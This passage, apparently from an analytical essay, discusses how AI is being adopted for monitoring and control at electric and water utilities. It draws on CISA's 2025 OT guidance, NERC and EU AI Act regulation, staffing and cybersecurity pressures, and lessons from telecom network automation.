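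*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that Dairyland Power Cooperative launched VoltWrite, a private generative AI platform, and now offers it for sale to other rural electric cooperatives. In one use, field inspectors wear augmented-reality glasses linked to VoltWrite. Here too the system gives advice, and the inspector is standing in front of the equipment and can see whether that advice makes sense.

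Forecasting is a less obvious case. The South Carolina utility Santee Cooper has partnered with Google on AI-driven forecasting, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. A forecasting tool officially only advises, but if a utility feeds its forecasts straight into the program that schedules generators, an error can affect the equipment without anyone having approved the forecast.

Stewart and colleagues also write that grid operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. Isolating a fault goes beyond monitoring because it means disconnecting the damaged section, though a person may still do that after the software locates it.

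AI that directly controls equipment is easier to find in industrial plants. In early 2022, software from the automation company Yokogawa controlled the valves of a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days. Staff had done this by hand because conventional controllers couldn't. The plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the software in 2023. The job was narrow, and Yokogawa had first trained the software on a simulator of the plant.

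*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives a broader description. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries. Some modern industrial controllers, the small computers that run individual pumps or production lines, contain trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. The last two tasks involve acting on equipment, but the models are small, trained beforehand and confined to one machine or process.

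Language models, the kind of AI whose behaviour is hardest to test, usually work further from the plant's equipment than predictive models do. CISA places them mostly in companies' business networks, where they may analyse data exported from the plant.

### What the rules allow

The agencies published their voluntary guidance on 3 December 2025. They advise companies to limit AI's active control of OT when no person is in the loop, and they write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also say that every process that uses AI should be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control. They recommend testing first on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems that are not in service, and only then in production.

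Much of this resembles the NGMN Alliance's 2010 list for SON, including the logs and the off switch. CISA goes further by recommending that data flow out of the plant to the AI system without giving that system lasting access back in. An AI that can only receive data can't control the plant, so this design enforces an open loop more firmly than requiring human approval would. To close the loop later, a company would have to build a path into its control network, which an attacker might also use.

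Under the guidance, companies should also compare false alarms with the number of real faults. CISA gives a fictional example in which AI predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Suppose a company runs 1,000 monthly checks on its generators, and in 10 of those checks the generator is about to fail. The software catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50, so only 9 of its 59 warnings are correct. If the software only advises, staff make about 50 unnecessary inspections, but if it could shut generators down by itself, it would take working ones out of service about 50 times to prevent 9 failures.

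Binding rules for American electricity companies have so far barely addressed AI. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory cybersecurity standards, but almost all of them predate generative AI and neither permit nor forbid it, according to a commentary on Energy Central. Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the sector and expected standards to fall behind adoption.

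Virtualization, a related technology that lets one physical machine run several separate software computers, gives an idea of the pace. It had been routine in data centres for many years when NERC requested approval of updated standards for it in July 2024. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved them in March 2026. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), they take effect on 1 April 2028, although the rule it describes, the first quarter to begin at least 24 months after 26 May 2026, seems to give 1 July. Either date is almost four years after the request, and several generations of AI models can be released and replaced in that time.

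Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president, said operations were changing faster than the standards, the American Public Power Association reported. NERC is exploring a parallel, more flexible set of standards that would better suit cloud services and outside suppliers, according to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026).

Regulation may also lead small utilities to adopt AI before large ones. Stewart and colleagues observe that many smaller utilities adopted cloud services quickly because they face less regulation, and they suspect the same is true of AI. In telecoms, by contrast, one of the largest operators, AT&T, was an early buyer of centralized SON. Large utilities have their own test facilities and can bargain with suppliers, while small ones mostly buy finished products. If small utilities adopt AI first, the first companies to depend on it would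 be those least able to test it.

The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, but they don't apply yet. The Act classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of such systems will have to manage risks, keep logs, and design the product so that people can oversee, override and stop it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

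The duties are narrower than they may sound. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, and gives water pressure monitoring as an example. A program that only chooses the cheapest hours for pumping might not fit that description. A closed loop with a competent supervisor and a stop button could also comply with the Act's human oversight requirement, because the Act doesn't require a person to approve each action.

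### What to expect, and how to tell

The telecom record suggests four expectations for utilities. To make them testable, the table also lists evidence that would count against each if it appeared by the end of 2028.

| Expectation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| AI advises on a task before it acts on it | Most utilities that let AI control equipment skipped the advisory stage |
| Narrow functions come first | Utilities let AI manage whole networks before single pumps or local lines |
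| Companies grant authority task by task | Utilities give one system general control over many kinds of equipment at once |
| Interfaces and liability delay adoption, as well as distrust | Utilities with modern equipment and clear contracts adopt no sooner than similar ones without them |

The expectation about advice is probably the safest, since current uses in grids already fit it. But nobody could act on advice in time for tasks that take milliseconds. For those tasks, a company could run a new program beside an existing relay and record when the program would have tripped the line. The relay would stay in control, so the test wouldn't put the line at risk.

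Work outside telecoms also supports deciding task by task how much authority to give automation. Stewart and colleagues suggest that high-consequence actions such as autonomous protection may need fallback and manual modes, whereas low-consequence work such as customers' energy reports can tolerate more automation. The boundary is hard to draw because the consequences of an action can change with the circumstances. Turning down a pump is a minor action on most days but a serious one while firefighters are drawing water from the same main.

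Old equipment is likely to delay automation at utilities at least as much as it delayed SON. CISA lists as problems devices without standard data formats, AI that may be too slow for real-time control, and vendors that don't disclose what their products connect to. SON suppliers had to work with the management systems of three large equipment vendors, whereas a water company may have pumps and controllers from a dozen makers, some installed decades ago.

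Liability is harder to separate from distrust, because a manager who fears a lawsuit and one who doubts the software will both keep the approval step. Stewart and colleagues write that AI creates new boundaries of shared risk among utilities, vendors, regulators and developers, and that some suppliers may not survive in the long term. A useful test would compare utilities that use the same product under different contracts. If utilities remove the approval step sooner when the supplier accepts more of the liability, distrust can't be the whole explanation.

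### Should utilities move faster than operators did?

Staff shortages are one reason to adopt automatic control. Like Elisa, a utility could have much more work for the same number of staff, particularly if it has new data centres to connect and experienced engineers about to retire. Stewart and colleagues argue that the choices of consumers and industry now exceed people's ability to process them. If a water company has one person on duty at night, the realistic alternative to automatic control may be that nobody responds for an hour, so it would be unfair to judge the software against an attentive expert.

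Competition also matters, though less directly than in telecoms, because many utilities have no local rival. Stewart and colleagues report that smaller utilities adopt AI partly because they fear missing out on savings, and that suppliers are racing to add it to their products. They also warn that early adopters bear the consequences of poor implementations. A utility under no pressure from competitors can wait for others to find the faults, if someone else goes first and publishes the results.

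Cyberattacks are a stronger argument for automation. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water companies, notes in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) that attackers increasingly target industrial control systems. An automated attack can move through a network faster than an engineer can read the alerts, so a defence that waits for approval may come too late.

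Whether software should act without approval depends on the action. Software could cut off one office computer, and staff could reconnect it ten minutes later if the alarm was false. Automatically shutting down a water treatment plant is riskier, because an attacker who knew which signals triggered the shutdown could stop the water supply by imitating them.

However, CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Bainbridge raised this concern earlier, and it is more serious where manual control is the last safeguard. Relying on the same supplier is another risk. If a hundred small utilities buy the same product, they may also share its errors, as AT&T's telephone switches did in 1990.

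The technology outages of November 2026 are relevant to one part of this argument, the pressure to install security patches quickly. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports failures within about a week at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration, where a network fault stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. The problems appeared to come from routine updates, patches and other malfunctions. The US government saw no sign that they were connected or that attackers had caused them, and officials did not attribute them to AI.

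AI is indirectly linked to the outages because AI tools are finding more security flaws, and organizations are hurrying to patch them before attackers can use them. The director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such patching. Speed may have had little to do with Microsoft's failure, though. The company traced it partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer and that had been in use for months.

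One outage that officials linked to patching is weak evidence, but utilities do face a dilemma because they can't easily take a control system out of service to test a patch. Rushing a patch could cause an outage, but the known flaw stays open until the patch is installed. A utility can gain some time by disconnecting the vulnerable equipment from outside networks. It can then patch one pumping station or substation and watch it through a busy day before patching the rest.
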